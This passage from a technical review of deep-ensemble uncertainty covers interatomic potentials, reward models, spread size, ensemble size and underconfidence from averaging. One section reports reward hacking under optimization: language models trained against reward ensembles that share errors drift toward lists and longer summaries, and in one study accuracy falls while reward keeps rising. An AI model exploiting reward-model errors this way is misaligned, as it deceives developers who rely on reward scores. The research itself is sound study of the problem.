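Perez and colleagues tested this on tungsten, using a potential whose energy is linear in its parameters. They trained on 7,000 energies and 122,853 force components, and drew 500 models from the box. The DFT value fell outside the range of the 500 predictions for only 2.1% of test energies and 3.3% of test forces. They then computed properties that were not in the training data, and divided the potential's error by the standard deviation of the 500 models' predictions. The ratio averaged 1.21 for the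 energies of different crystal structures, 0.99 for the energies of extra atoms in the crystal, 0.89 for stiffness, 0.52 for volumes and 0.24 for surface energies. It would average 0.80 if the errors were Gaussian and the standard deviations were the right size. Without calibration, the standard deviations therefore ranged from about a third too small to more than three times too large.

The team also applied the method to MACE-MPA-0, a general-purpose neural network potential. They fitted a linear correction to its energies on half of a data set covering 89 elements, and about 1% of the other half fell outside the predicted range.

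Perez and colleagues used tungsten defects to test the simpler potential, and they trained no deep ensemble in either case. *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Mehdi, Cho and Isayev, 2026) nevertheless cites their work as showing that ensemble disagreement misses misspecification for MACE-MPA-0 on tungsten defects. The results of Perez and colleagues show that errors from a limited model can dominate and that a method can estimate them roughly, but they don't measure how much of the error an ordinary ensemble would have missed. The method is consistent with Afrin and Shihab's proof because it uses the labels, starting from the errors on the training data, which the spread doesn't include.

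Kermode tested the method of Perez and colleagues on silicon. Its force regions were meant to contain 90% of the true forces, but they contained 95% for one potential and 84% for the other.

### Reward models that agree on bad answers

Shared errors matter more under optimization, such as when developers select or train for high scores from a reward model. If every reward model in an ensemble overrates the same kind of answer, optimization will tend to favor such answers, and the ensemble members will disagree little about them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the result of optimizing against it converges to a language model tuned to the biased average reward.

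In the classic experiment, from *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. From these they built two kinds of five-member ensemble, one whose members had different pretraining seeds and one whose members shared the same pretrained weights and differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

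The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, so their accuracy did not show how they would differ when selecting answers. When two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time. Models with the same pretrained weights agreed more often and tended to overrate one another's choices.

The more varied ensembles were also better at selecting answers. In a summarisation task with the largest reward models, the team used a still larger reward model as a judge to compare the selected summaries with those of the original language model. Summaries selected by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models that differed in fine-tuning seed raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five that differed in pretraining seed raised it to 90%. The judge was trained on the same preference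 data, so it could share the errors being tested. A second judge without that training also rated the pretraining ensembles higher on this task, but identified more cases in which further training on the reward made the answers worse.

These gains came mostly from averaging. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the five scores from their mean, which lowers the combined score more when the members disagree more. This did slightly better than the plain mean for smaller models on summarisation, but the method of combining the scores generally made little difference.

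Some errors remained common to every member, even with different pretraining seeds:

- In the assistant task, about half of the answers became lists after training against the ensemble. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, and the longest sequence of text they shared with the source also doubled.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and dropped numbers, since a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong.

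Preferred summaries in the human data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. The reward models all learned this weak correlation and extrapolated it to lengths far beyond those in the data, where there were no labels to correct the error.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) tested how closely disagreement follows the true reward. The experiment treated a "gold" reward model as the truth and trained two reward models, with different seeds, on preference data labeled by the gold model. The correlation between their disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on answers from a generator trained to find cases of high disagreement. Large disagreement was therefore a useful sign of a bad answer, but small disagreement was a poor guide to quality. This is an indirect test of whether disagreement tracks error, because the gold score measures the quality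 of the answer rather than the error of the reward models. The test also can't count shared errors, because a search for disagreement misses answers that both models overrate equally.

### How much diversity helps

Jiménez and colleagues conclude from the bias problem that variance-based estimates of model uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete. They recommend checking bias separately on held-out data and treating the estimates as lower bounds. The spread is a lower bound on the typical error of one member, but it can be larger than the error of the members' average if they share little error.

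Making the members less alike can reduce shared error. Networks share an error only when it has the same cause in each, so members with different data, architectures or pretraining may err in different directions. Suppose five members have a squared shared error of b² = 1 and a variance between members of v = 0.05, with no noise. The error of their mean is 1.00 and the spread is 0.22. Now suppose that a more varied set of five members, each as accurate as before, turns half of b² into differences between members. The mean's squared error becomes 0.5 + 0.55/5 = 0.61, so the error falls to 0.78 while the spread rises to 0.74. The prediction is more accurate and the spread reflects more of the remaining error, but it still doesn't reflect the half of b² that the members share.

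How much shared error a more diverse ensemble exposes depends on what differs between its members. Changing the sample of training data has done little. Lu and colleagues trained eight further groups of networks on different random subsets of their liquid silicon data, and the correlation between errors was 0.88, no lower than the original 0.85. All the subsets came from the same five simulations, so anything missing from those simulations was missing from every subset. In a synthetic test, Jiménez and colleagues trained networks on 20 independent data sets, with 10 random starts each, to measure how much predictions really vary. An ordinary deep ensemble understated this variation, and so did ensembles trained on resampled data. Khan and Šiljak also trained their networks on resampled data, and they doubt that a more diverse ensemble would fix their problem as long as every member ignores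 how the block moves.

In the reward-model results, varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying only the fine-tuning seed. The best ensemble gained 4.7 percentage points over a single model, and fine-tuning seeds alone accounted for 2.0 of those points. But the pretraining runs used the same architecture and source of text, and every reward model learned from the same human preferences, so the members could still share errors.

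Combining different model families didn't solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems, rewarding it when four evaluators judged its solutions correct. The evaluators came from four developers' model families: Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator. Accuracy improved at first but fell with longer training, while the reward kept rising. One of the four evaluators was the model being trained, so part of the late rise may have come from that model overrating its own solutions.

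The most direct way to expose a shared error is to vary its suspected cause. Kellner and colleagues trained potentials on five different versions of DFT, so the ensemble members differed where the approximations did. They then used experimental data on 222 molecules and 44 solids to set how much weight each version gets and how widely the combinations should vary. For the densities and structures of liquids, which the calibration did not include, the predictions matched experiment as well as the best available DFT method, and the spread was a usable guide to their reliability. Using different versions of DFT made much of the error in the training labels visible, but the size of the spread came from comparison with experiment. The five versions also belong to related families of approximations, and the spread would still not reveal an error common to all of them.

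Researchers who know the source of a shared bias can measure it without an ensemble. Kermode estimated the bias of the hot silicon snapshots from their training labels and added it to the uncertainty of the defect energies, which brought coverage close to the intended level. Kermode devised this correction after seeing the intervals fail, so it still needs a test on a material where the answer is not known in advance.

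## What sets the size of the spread

The spread v between members depends on the training recipe as well as the problem. Changing what varies between members can make the spread several times larger or smaller while hardly changing the ensemble's prediction error.

The spread depends on how the members' training differs, as a simple average shows. Suppose that each member is trained by computing the mean of 100 measurements, which have a standard deviation of 1. This mean typically differs from the true mean by 0.10. Members that start from different initial guesses all reach the same mean, so their spread is zero. Members that each use a bootstrap resample (100 draws with replacement) have a spread of about 0.10, which matches the typical error. Members that each use a random 90% of the measurements have a spread of only 0.033, because any two of them share most of their data. If the ensembles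 are large, the average predictions of all three are practically identical despite their different spreads.

In neural networks, unlike in this example, random starting weights do change the result. Some methods also vary the training data. *Distorted-Wave calculations of atomic ionization by bare ions and antiprotons* (2026) trains each of five networks on a random 90% of the projectile–target pairs and uses the remaining pairs to decide when to stop. It treats the resulting spread as an indicator of agreement, not as a calibrated interval, which is sensible given how much data the networks share.

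### What makes members differ

Training amplifies small differences. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that two training runs on a graphics processor could produce different predictions even with the same starting weights and the same batches of data. On Google's TPU chips, such runs always produced identical networks. *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) reports that this non-deterministic computation can be enough to create a varied ensemble of image classifiers, and that no combination of sources of randomness was clearly best.

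Researchers disagree about which source of spread matters most. Fort and colleagues found that starting weights contributed more than data order, while *FAIR-Ensemble* (2023) identifies data order as the main source. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may explain part of the disagreement, since Fort and colleagues found that data order mattered more at higher rates.

The contributions of starting weights and data order also overlap. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the standard deviation of a language model's final loss over five runs as 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two contributions were independent, the combined figure would have been 0.0105. Five runs are too few to establish the difference, but the pattern fits the idea that any small disturbance produces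 most of the possible variation.

Members from a single training run are much more alike than members trained separately. Snapshot ensembles save the network at several points during one run, sometimes while the learning rate rises and falls in cycles. Other methods train one network and sample new weights around it. Fort and colleagues compared five members of each kind, trained on photographs of animals and vehicles and tested on pictures of house numbers. None of the labels the networks could choose was correct for these pictures, so every prediction was wrong. They measured disagreement by summing the divergence of each member's class probabilities from the members' average.

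| Source of the five members | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Separate runs with different starting weights | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one trained network | 0.155 |
| Points along one training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian around one network, with correlated weights | 0.087 |
| Gaussian around one network, with independent weights | 0.034 |

The largest value is eleven times the smallest, although the error rate is 100% in every row.

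A dropout ensemble uses one network and switches off a different random set of its units for each prediction. The fraction of units switched off is an explicit control on the spread. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) raised this fraction from 10% and obtained wider uncertainty bands for the energy of stretched diamond. The bands barely changed for compressed diamond, and at 80% the network could no longer learn the shape of the energy curve. The team found no general rule for choosing the fraction.

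The spread of a bootstrap ensemble also depends, less obviously, on the unit of resampling. The forces on atoms in one configuration depend on one another, so Kurniawan and colleagues resampled whole configurations, but the spread was still often too small for forces. They suggest the cause is that the configurations, which are successive moments of the same simulations, are near-duplicates. A resample that omits one moment usually contains another much like it, so the members are trained on almost the same data.

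An ordinary deep ensemble omits variation in the training data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* measures how much disagreement this leaves out on four classification tasks. For three of them, it trains 25 networks on each of 25 randomly reweighted copies of the data. For the large ImageNet collection, it trains ten networks on each of ten copies. It then splits the disagreement into a part due to the random seed and a part due to the data. The data part is 11% of the seed part for CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs), 30% for ImageNet, 37% for news articles and 66% for skin lesions, which had only 900 training images.

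An ordinary ensemble recovered most of the seed part. By these figures, it captured about 88% of the total mutual information for CIFAR-10 and about half for the skin lesions. Mutual information behaves like a squared spread when differences are small, so the equivalent spread would be about 6% too small for CIFAR-10 and 29% too small for the skin lesions. Both shortfalls are far smaller than the factor of four or five in the song data.

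### A formula for very wide networks

Theory gives v exactly for one idealised kind of network. In *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) consider infinitely wide networks trained on squared error, in very small steps, until they fit every training label. Each weight moves so little during training that the output is effectively a linear function of the weights.

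Two functions of pairs of inputs, called kernels, then determine the result. K(x, x′) is the covariance between the outputs at x and x′ before training, taken over the random starting weights. Θ(x, x′), the neural tangent kernel, describes how strongly a training step on x′ moves the output at x. If X stands for the training inputs, Y for their labels and f₀ for a member's random function before training, the member's final prediction is

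$$f(x)=a\,Y+\big[f_0(x)-a\,f_0(X)\big],\qquad a=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}.$$

The term aY is the same for every member. The bracket is whatever remains of the member's starting function after training has corrected it at the training inputs. Over random starts, the predictions follow a Gaussian distribution with mean aY and variance

$$v(x)=K(x,x)-2\,a\,K(X,x)+a\,K(X,X)\,a^{\top}.$$

This variance does not depend on the labels, so replacing them all could completely change the ensemble's errors without changing its spread at any input. At a training input the spread is zero, however noisy the label. If every member started from the function f₀ = 0, the spread would be zero everywhere, but the average prediction would stay the same.

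It is tempting to read the members as samples from a Bayesian posterior, which is the distribution that results from starting with a prior distribution over functions and conditioning on the data. For a Gaussian prior with kernel k and noise-free labels, the posterior variance is

$$k(x,x)-k(x,X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}\,k(X,x).$$

The formula for v takes this form only if K and Θ are proportional, so that one kernel describes both the starting functions and the way training corrects them. They are generally not proportional, because K matches only the part of Θ that comes from the last layer's weights, and Θ also includes a part from all the earlier layers. The starting functions therefore have less variance than they would if Θ were their kernel.

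One remedy is to train only the last layer, which replaces Θ with K and gives a genuine posterior, but then the earlier layers learn nothing. He and colleagues instead train all the layers and supply the missing variance by adding to each member a fixed random function δ(x) with covariance Θ − K. To construct δ, they draw a second set of starting weights, set those in the last layer to zero, and multiply the result by the gradient of the untrained network's output with respect to its weights. This takes little computation. If the labels are noisy, they also add separate noise to each member's training labels and penalize the member for moving away from its starting weights.

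In a made-up example with one training input, K is 1 at both the training and the test input and 0.8 between them, while Θ is 2 at both and 1.2 between them. Then a = 0.6, and the ordinary ensemble has variance v = 1 − 0.96 + 0.36 = 0.40 and a spread of 0.63. With the added function, the variance is 2 − 1.2²/2 = 1.28 and the spread is 1.13. Both ensembles predict 0.6 times the training label on average. He et al. prove that the modified spread is never smaller than the ordinary one when the ensemble has infinitely many wide members.

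A posterior's spread can still be the wrong size. Posterior intervals have the stated coverage if the true function behaves like a random draw from the prior, and here the prior is a by-product of the architecture and the scale of the initial weights. He et al. acknowledge that the models are always misspecified in practice, so they cannot say in general when wider intervals will help.

Their experiments fit this caution. In networks with two hidden layers of 512 units and 20 training points, the modified ensembles closely matched the theoretical posterior, while ordinary ensembles were overconfident away from the data. On flight delays, the modified ensembles did slightly worse than ordinary ones when the test flights came soon after the training period, but better on flights later in the year. On handwritten digits mixed with unfamiliar letters, the modified ensembles made far fewer confident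 mistakes. A similar test with a larger network and colour photographs showed no clear difference. For classification, the team also had to tune a scaling factor that affects how cautious the predictions are, so the theory did not determine the size of the uncertainty.

Real networks depart from the assumptions in a way that directly affects v. In the idealised case, the order of the data doesn't affect the final function, so all the variation comes from the starting weights, but the language-model runs suggest that data order alone produces a large share of it in practice. Real networks also learn new internal features during training, whereas the theory assumes the features stay fixed. The formula explains why the spread need not match the error, but it can't predict the spread of a typical deep ensemble.

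### Training the spread to match the error

A developer can also put the spread into the training loss. A shallow ensemble is a single network whose members are separate output units, or heads, that share all the earlier layers. In *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble*, Schäfer, Kellner and colleagues (2026) train the heads of interatomic potentials jointly, using the loss for learned variances with σ² replaced by the heads' squared spread. Training then widens the spread where the heads' average is wrong and narrows it where the average is accurate.

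Because the loss rewards the heads for disagreeing by the right amount, the spread now includes noise and shared error, as far as these show up in the training data. It therefore estimates the total error and no longer isolates model uncertainty.

Schäfer and colleagues tested the method on five materials. They computed the factor that would scale the spread to match the errors on held-out data, where 1 means no correction is needed. When the loss covered both energies and forces, the factors for forces were between 1.0 and 1.2. Those for energies were between 0.9 and 1.0, except for an ionic liquid, where the factor was 0.6, so the spread was about 1.7 times too large.

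The benefit extended only to quantities in the loss. Training the spread on energies alone left the force uncertainties for the ionic liquid much too small for boron and fluorine atoms but about right for the other elements, so no single factor could correct both groups. Heads with purely random differences did worse on every material, even after rescaling, than using the same uncertainty for every input.

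The shared layers had to be trained as well. The team scored energy uncertainties on a scale where a constant uncertainty scores 0% and a stated uncertainty that always equals the actual error scores 100%. For the ionic liquid, one approach scored −138% when only the heads were retrained and 66% when the whole network was. With the shared layers frozen, the heads received almost the same inputs for unusual low-density structures as for ordinary ones, so their predictions could not differ more for the unusual structures.

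For energies, shallow ensembles need little more computation than one network. For forces, each head needs its own gradient, and with 32 heads a pass through the training data took 2.7 to 17 times as long as for a single network, depending on the architecture. Training on energy uncertainty first and then briefly fine-tuning the whole network on both energy and force uncertainty cut total training time by up to 96%. The study reports no results for fully separate networks, which Gillis and Trappenberg rate as the strongest source of uncertainty estimates, so it doesn't show which kind of ensemble is better.

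### How many members

Even if v were the right size, a few members would give a poor estimate of it. Let S be the spread, computed with M − 1 as the divisor. If the members are independent Gaussian draws, (M − 1)S²/v follows a chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. With five members, 95% of that distribution lies between 0.484 and 11.14, so the 95% interval for the true standard deviation √v runs from √(4/11.14) = 0.60 to √(4/0.484) = 2.87 times S. For the five predictions with a spread of 0.22, the interval is 0.13 to 0.64.

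This uncertainty lowers coverage even in the ideal case where the outcome y behaves exactly like one more Gaussian member. The difference between y and the ensemble mean then has variance v(1 + 1/M) and is independent of S. Dividing it by its estimated standard deviation gives

$$T=\frac{y-\bar\mu}{S\sqrt{1+1/M}},$$

which follows Student's t distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. An interval of ± kS contains the outcome when |T| is at most k/√(1 + 1/M). For five members and k = 1.645, that limit is 1.50, and the probability is 79% instead of 90%. Dividing the variance by M shrinks the spread by a factor of √(4/5) and lowers coverage to 75%.

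To reach 90% coverage, k must be 2.34, which is the 95th percentile of the t distribution (2.13) multiplied by √1.2. If the spread is calculated with M as the divisor, k must be 2.61.

| Members | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, relative to the spread | Coverage of mean ± 1.645 spreads | Factor needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 71% | 3.37 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 79% | 2.34 |
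| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 85% | 1.92 |
| 32 | 0.80 to 1.33 | 88% | 1.72 |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 | just under 90% | 1.67 |

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) uses ten networks, divides the variance by ten and reports a band of two spreads either side of the mean. By the same calculation, this band would contain about 90% of outcomes in the ideal case, rather than the 95% normally expected within two standard deviations.

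Using the factor from the table restores average coverage in the ideal case without any extra networks. However, five-member intervals with the factor 2.34 are about a third wider on average than intervals from an unlimited ensemble, and their widths vary by chance from one input to the next. If v were the same everywhere, a tenth of inputs would have a spread below 0.52√v and another tenth a spread above 1.39√v.

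Published advice on ensemble size varies with the purpose. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026), four models generally estimated model uncertainty as well as ten on multiple-choice questions. Kurniawan and colleagues used 100 members so that the mean and spread would stabilize. Schäfer and colleagues tried 4 to 64 heads and found 32 sufficient, although training on barium titanate occasionally gave miscalibrated results even with 64. The t distribution doesn't apply to those heads, because they train together and the loss adjusts their spread directly.

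A small number of members cannot explain the worst results. In the song experiment, having only five networks and dividing by M would alone have lowered the coverage of the 80% intervals to about 65%, but the measured coverage was 20%. More members would have closed only a small part of the gap, because the rest comes from noise and from errors the members share.

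## When an ensemble is underconfident

Most of the ensembles described so far have too little spread, but an ensemble's predicted uncertainty can also be larger than its errors justify. Averaging is often the cause, because it makes predictions more accurate without reducing the predicted uncertainty to match. In classification, the averaged probability of the chosen class is then too low. In regression, the total predictive variance can be too large, and in some cases the spread can be too.

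### Averaging class probabilities

Suppose two classifiers judge whether an image shows a cat or a dog, and the two animals are equally common. Each classifier's evidence is independent of the other's once the animal is known. Both give "cat" a probability of 0.8, so the average is 0.8. But a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and the odds from independent evidence multiply when the animals are equally common. The correct combined odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94.

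If two binary classifiers make independent errors, and each is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64 out of 68), but their average confidence is only 80%. They disagree in the remaining 32% of cases, where the averaged probability of 50% is well calibrated. Over all cases, the average confidence is 70%, but the accuracy is 80% if a coin toss settles ties. A third classifier of the same kind raises the accuracy to 90% but leaves the average confidence at 70%.

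Members of a deep ensemble are far from independent. If two members always gave identical predictions, their agreement would add no information and 0.8 would be correct. The size of the bias therefore depends on how much the members' errors differ.

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives its chosen class. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, proved that an ensemble's confidence is at most the average of its members' confidences, even if the members aren't independent. This is because no member can give the ensemble's chosen class more probability than it gives its own. The ensemble's confidence is lower than the average whenever a member chooses another class. For example, if two members give "cat" a probability of 0.8 and a third gives "cat" 0.4 and "dog" 0.6, the members' confidences average 0.73, but the ensemble's confidence in "cat" is only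 0.67.

If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy. An ensemble that is more accurate than its members must then be underconfident on average.

This result concerns the chosen class, averaged over all inputs. If every member predicts a given class, such as "cat", with the right average frequency, so does the ensemble. Wu and Gales also left open what happens at each confidence level.

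### Overconfident members hide the effect

Averaging had a reputation for improving calibration because it makes predictions less confident, and many neural networks are overconfident. In 2021, Rahaman and Thiery's *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* used temperature scaling to separate the effect of averaging from the networks' overconfidence. Temperature scaling raises each class probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature T above 1 makes the predictions less confident and a T below 1 makes them more confident, without changing the chosen class. Researchers find the best T using held-out labelled examples.

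They measured the expected calibration error, which is the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. It doesn't show whether the predictions are overconfident or underconfident. These are their results for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Predictions | Accuracy | Calibration error (percentage points) |
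|---|---|---|
| Single networks, overconfident as trained | 70.8% | 9.8 |
| Average of those networks | 78.4% | 5.9 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1 |
| Average of the calibrated networks | 78.4% | 13.2 |
| Average of the original networks, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4 |

The proof by Wu and Gales explains much of the 13.2 points. Averaging raised accuracy by 7.6 points but could not raise confidence, so a gap of roughly that size was inevitable. Disagreement between the members widened the gap by lowering confidence.

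Even the uncalibrated networks produced an ensemble that was partly underconfident. Their average confidence was at most 70.8 + 9.8 = 80.6%, so the ensemble's was also at most 80.6%, or 2.2 points above its accuracy. Overconfidence alone can't explain the ensemble's calibration error of 5.9, so averaging must have made at least some of the predictions underconfident.

Training methods that make networks less confident leave less overconfidence for averaging to cancel. One such method, mixup, trains networks on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions. Rahaman and Thiery used it to train networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested them on noisy images. Averaging the networks' predictions raised the calibration error from 6.6 to 15.1 points, although it also raised accuracy from 59.4% to 64.6%. Fitting a single temperature after averaging reduced the error to 1.65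 points.

Calibrating each member before averaging leaves the ensemble underconfident, because averaging lowers confidence. Applying one shared temperature to all members also works if the developer chooses it to calibrate the average. Rahaman and Thiery found that this leaves the members slightly overconfident, which offsets the effect of averaging. As few as 50 held-out images were enough to fit the temperature for CIFAR-10, but fitting it to the training images did not work.

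Sometimes the members' overconfidence and the effect of averaging cancel without any correction. Wu and Gales averaged the predictions of DenseNet-121 networks on CIFAR-100 and measured a calibration error of 1.6 points. The error stayed at 1.6 after they fitted a temperature to the average. The individual networks needed a higher temperature than their average did, so they were overconfident by about the amount that averaging removed.

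In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Rahaman and Thiery found that an ensemble's confidence rose relative to its accuracy as test images became less similar to the training images. The same ensemble can therefore be underconfident on familiar inputs and overconfident on unfamiliar ones, and no single temperature corrects both.

### El Niño forecasts

*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025) found the same bias in a forecasting problem with much larger ensembles. The study trained three ensembles of 100 networks on climate simulations. Each network takes three months of ocean temperatures, ocean heat content and winds. For each of the next 24 months, it predicts the probabilities of four equally common states of the tropical Pacific, ranging from La Niña (cool) to El Niño (warm).

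McAfee and Barnes compared the calibration of ensembles trained on different numbers of simulated years. Averaged over all forecast lengths, each ensemble was more accurate than any of its 100 members but had a larger calibration error than almost all of them. The averaged probability of the chosen state was too low, mainly in forecasts a few months ahead. Unfamiliar conditions don't explain the result, because the comparison used the years 1850 to 1949 in simulations kept out of training. The errors were small in absolute terms, and McAfee and Barnes still describe the ensembles as well calibrated.

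The members themselves were slightly underconfident at those short ranges. McAfee and Barnes suspect that learning all 24 months at once lets the noisy long-range forecasts interfere with the short-range ones. However, separate ten-member ensembles trained for forecasts 1, 6, 12 and 18 months ahead were still underconfident, so interference can't be the whole explanation.

The bias was large enough to affect other scores. For forecasts up to about three months ahead, the 100-member ensembles were more accurate than their best member but had a worse negative log-likelihood and Brier score (the squared error of the class probabilities). Fitting a separate temperature for each forecast length removed this disadvantage and brought the ensembles' calibration errors into the same range as their members' errors.

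Averaging was still worthwhile before the correction. Whatever the true outcome, an ensemble's Brier score is at least as good as the average score of its members, and the gain equals the variance of the predicted class probabilities across members, summed over the classes. An underconfident ensemble still gets this gain, although its score could have been better.

### Counting the scatter twice

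In regression, the total predictive variance can be too large for a similar reason. Suppose each member's learned variance matches that member's own squared error. Averaging the members' predictions lowers the squared error by v(1 − 1/M), where v is the variance between members, so the stated variance should fall by the same amount. But the formula for the total adds the squared spread, which also averages v(1 − 1/M) when computed with divisor M. The total is therefore too large by twice the squared spread.

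Yang and Yee (2023), in *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensemble in Multi-output Regression Task*, proved that this relation is exact for any outcome y:

$$(y-\bar\mu)^2-\sigma_*^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[(y-\mu_m)^2-\sigma_m^2\big]-\frac{2}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2.$$

The left side is the ensemble's squared error minus its predicted variance, so the ensemble is underconfident when the left side is negative on average. The first term on the right is the same difference averaged over the members. The last term is never positive, so averaging the members can only move the ensemble towards underconfidence.

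The underconfidence is small when noise makes up most of the error. In the running example, with noise variance 1, squared shared error 0.25, v = 0.25 and five members, a calibrated member has a learned variance of 1.5. The ensemble's total variance is 1.70 and its squared error is 1.30, so its intervals are 14% too wide and the nominal 90% interval covers 94% of outcomes. Without noise or shared error, the total variance would be 2M − 1 times the squared error, so five members would give intervals three times as wide as they should be.

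Yang and Yee tested ensembles on noise-free data. A deterministic solver calculated six aerodynamic coefficients of a missile at 9,800 combinations of speed, angle and fin position, and the team trained ensembles of 2, 4, 8 and 16 networks with learned variances. They then found a correction factor for each coefficient's predicted standard deviation. A factor below 1 means the total predictive variance was too large.

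| Members | Average factor | Range over the six coefficients | Stated standard deviation too large by | Prediction for calibrated members with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.771 | 0.549 to 1.061 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 | 0.345 | 0.257 to 0.472 | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |
| 8 | 0.186 | 0.133 to 0.270 | 5.4 times | 3.9 times |
| 16 | 0.135 | 0.088 to 0.199 | 7.4 times | 5.6 times |

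The factors show that uncertainty was overestimated, and more so in larger ensembles. The body of the paper reaches the same conclusion, although the abstract describes the trend as "underestimation of uncertainty".

The identity explains why the ensembles are underconfident better than it explains how underconfident they are. The last column gives values for the most favourable case, in which the members share no error, and the larger ensembles still exceed them. Their members probably did share error, because the root-mean-square error hardly changed with the number of members. Something else must have widened the stated uncertainty. A few networks with very large learned variances would be enough, since they would dominate the average, but Yang and Yee did not test this.

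One scale factor per coefficient corrected much of the average miscalibration. For two-member ensembles, the mean gap between stated and actual coverage fell from 0.076 to 0.034. A stricter score, which compares the stated standard deviation with the actual error within 20 groups of test points, fell proportionally less, from 0.206 to 0.159. A single factor can't correct groups whose uncertainties are wrong by different amounts.

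The correction also changed which missile configurations were chosen for the next simulations. Yang and Yee made these choices with the 16-member ensemble, balancing high predicted performance against high uncertainty. With the calibrated ensemble, the chosen configurations covered a much wider range of settings for the fins that control roll than with the uncalibrated one. They ran only one round of this search, so the effect on the final design is unknown.

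### A spread that is too wide

The spread of an ensemble's predictions can also be too large without a learned variance. Garain, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Calibration in Molecular Machine Learning*, used the variance of eight networks' predictions as the uncertainty in two tasks. One ensemble predicted the spatial extent of the electrons in small organic molecules from the QM9 data set. The other predicted energies and forces for acrolein, a small molecule, after training on only one of its two main shapes.

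The reported calibration error is the gap between stated and actual coverage, averaged over all coverage levels. If the prediction errors are Gaussian and the ensemble's spread is too large by the same factor r everywhere, this gap equals (2/π) arctan r − 1/2, so r can be estimated approximately from the reported calibration error.

| Prediction | Calibration error of the raw spread | Implied size of the spread |
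|---|---|---|
| Electronic extent, QM9 | 0.27 | 2.6 times too large |
| Acrolein energies, ordinary test set | 0.11 | 1.4 times too large |
| Acrolein energies, between the two shapes | 0.10 | 1.4 times too large |
| Acrolein force magnitudes | 0.37 | 4.8 times too large |

Garain and colleagues' own scale factor for the forces was 0.208, which also means the uncertainty was 4.8 times too large. They write in their conclusion that the acrolein ensembles underestimated uncertainty, but this factor and their results section both show that the ensembles overestimated it.

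By contrast, the spread was often too small for the silicon potentials of Lu and colleagues, which differed only in their starting weights. Garain and colleagues deliberately varied the acrolein networks' width, learning rate and activation function (the nonlinear step applied in each layer), so their accuracy varied widely. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification in Chemical Modeling* (Garain, 2024), a set of slides on the same work, lists energy errors of 0.05 to 0.07 kcal/mol for the four networks with one activation function and 0.16 to 0.41 kcal/mol for the four with the other. The weaker networks widen the spread, while averaging removes part of their error.

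Garain and colleagues expect their conclusions about miscalibration to also hold for ensembles of identical networks. These ensembles probably do need calibration too, but the silicon results are a good reason to doubt that they will be miscalibrated in the same direction.

The team tried three corrections, all fitted to held-out data without retraining the networks. Standard scaling multiplies every uncertainty by the same factor. Isotonic regression fits a flexible curve that never reverses the order of two uncertainties. GP-Normal uses a Gaussian process to learn a factor that can vary with the input. Isotonic regression lowered the calibration error to 0.01 for both QM9 and the acrolein forces, and the other two methods did about as well. Since a single factor worked nearly as well as the more flexible methods, most of the average miscalibration came from the overall scale of the uncertainties.

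Garain and colleagues then accepted a prediction without a new quantum-chemical calculation if twice its uncertainty was below 1 kcal/mol for energies or 10 kcal/mol/Å for forces.

| Correction | Energies accepted | Errors above the limit | Forces accepted | Errors above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,226 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Isotonic regression | 5,904 | 46 | 4,546 | 61 |
| Standard scaling | 5,875 | 44 | 4,518 | 60 |
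| GP-Normal | 5,945 | 48 | 4,549 | 61 |

The raw force uncertainties were so large that the rule rejected almost every prediction. Calibration made the rule usable, but about 1.3% of the forces it accepted had large errors. In one round of further training, the excessive uncertainties led the uncalibrated rule to select 10,045 new examples for calculation, nearly twice the 5,499 selected by the calibrated rule. The resulting networks were about equally accurate on a separate set of unfamiliar geometries, with energy errors of 0.26 kcal/mol for the uncalibrated rule and 0.23 kcal/mol for the calibrated one.

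### What decides the direction

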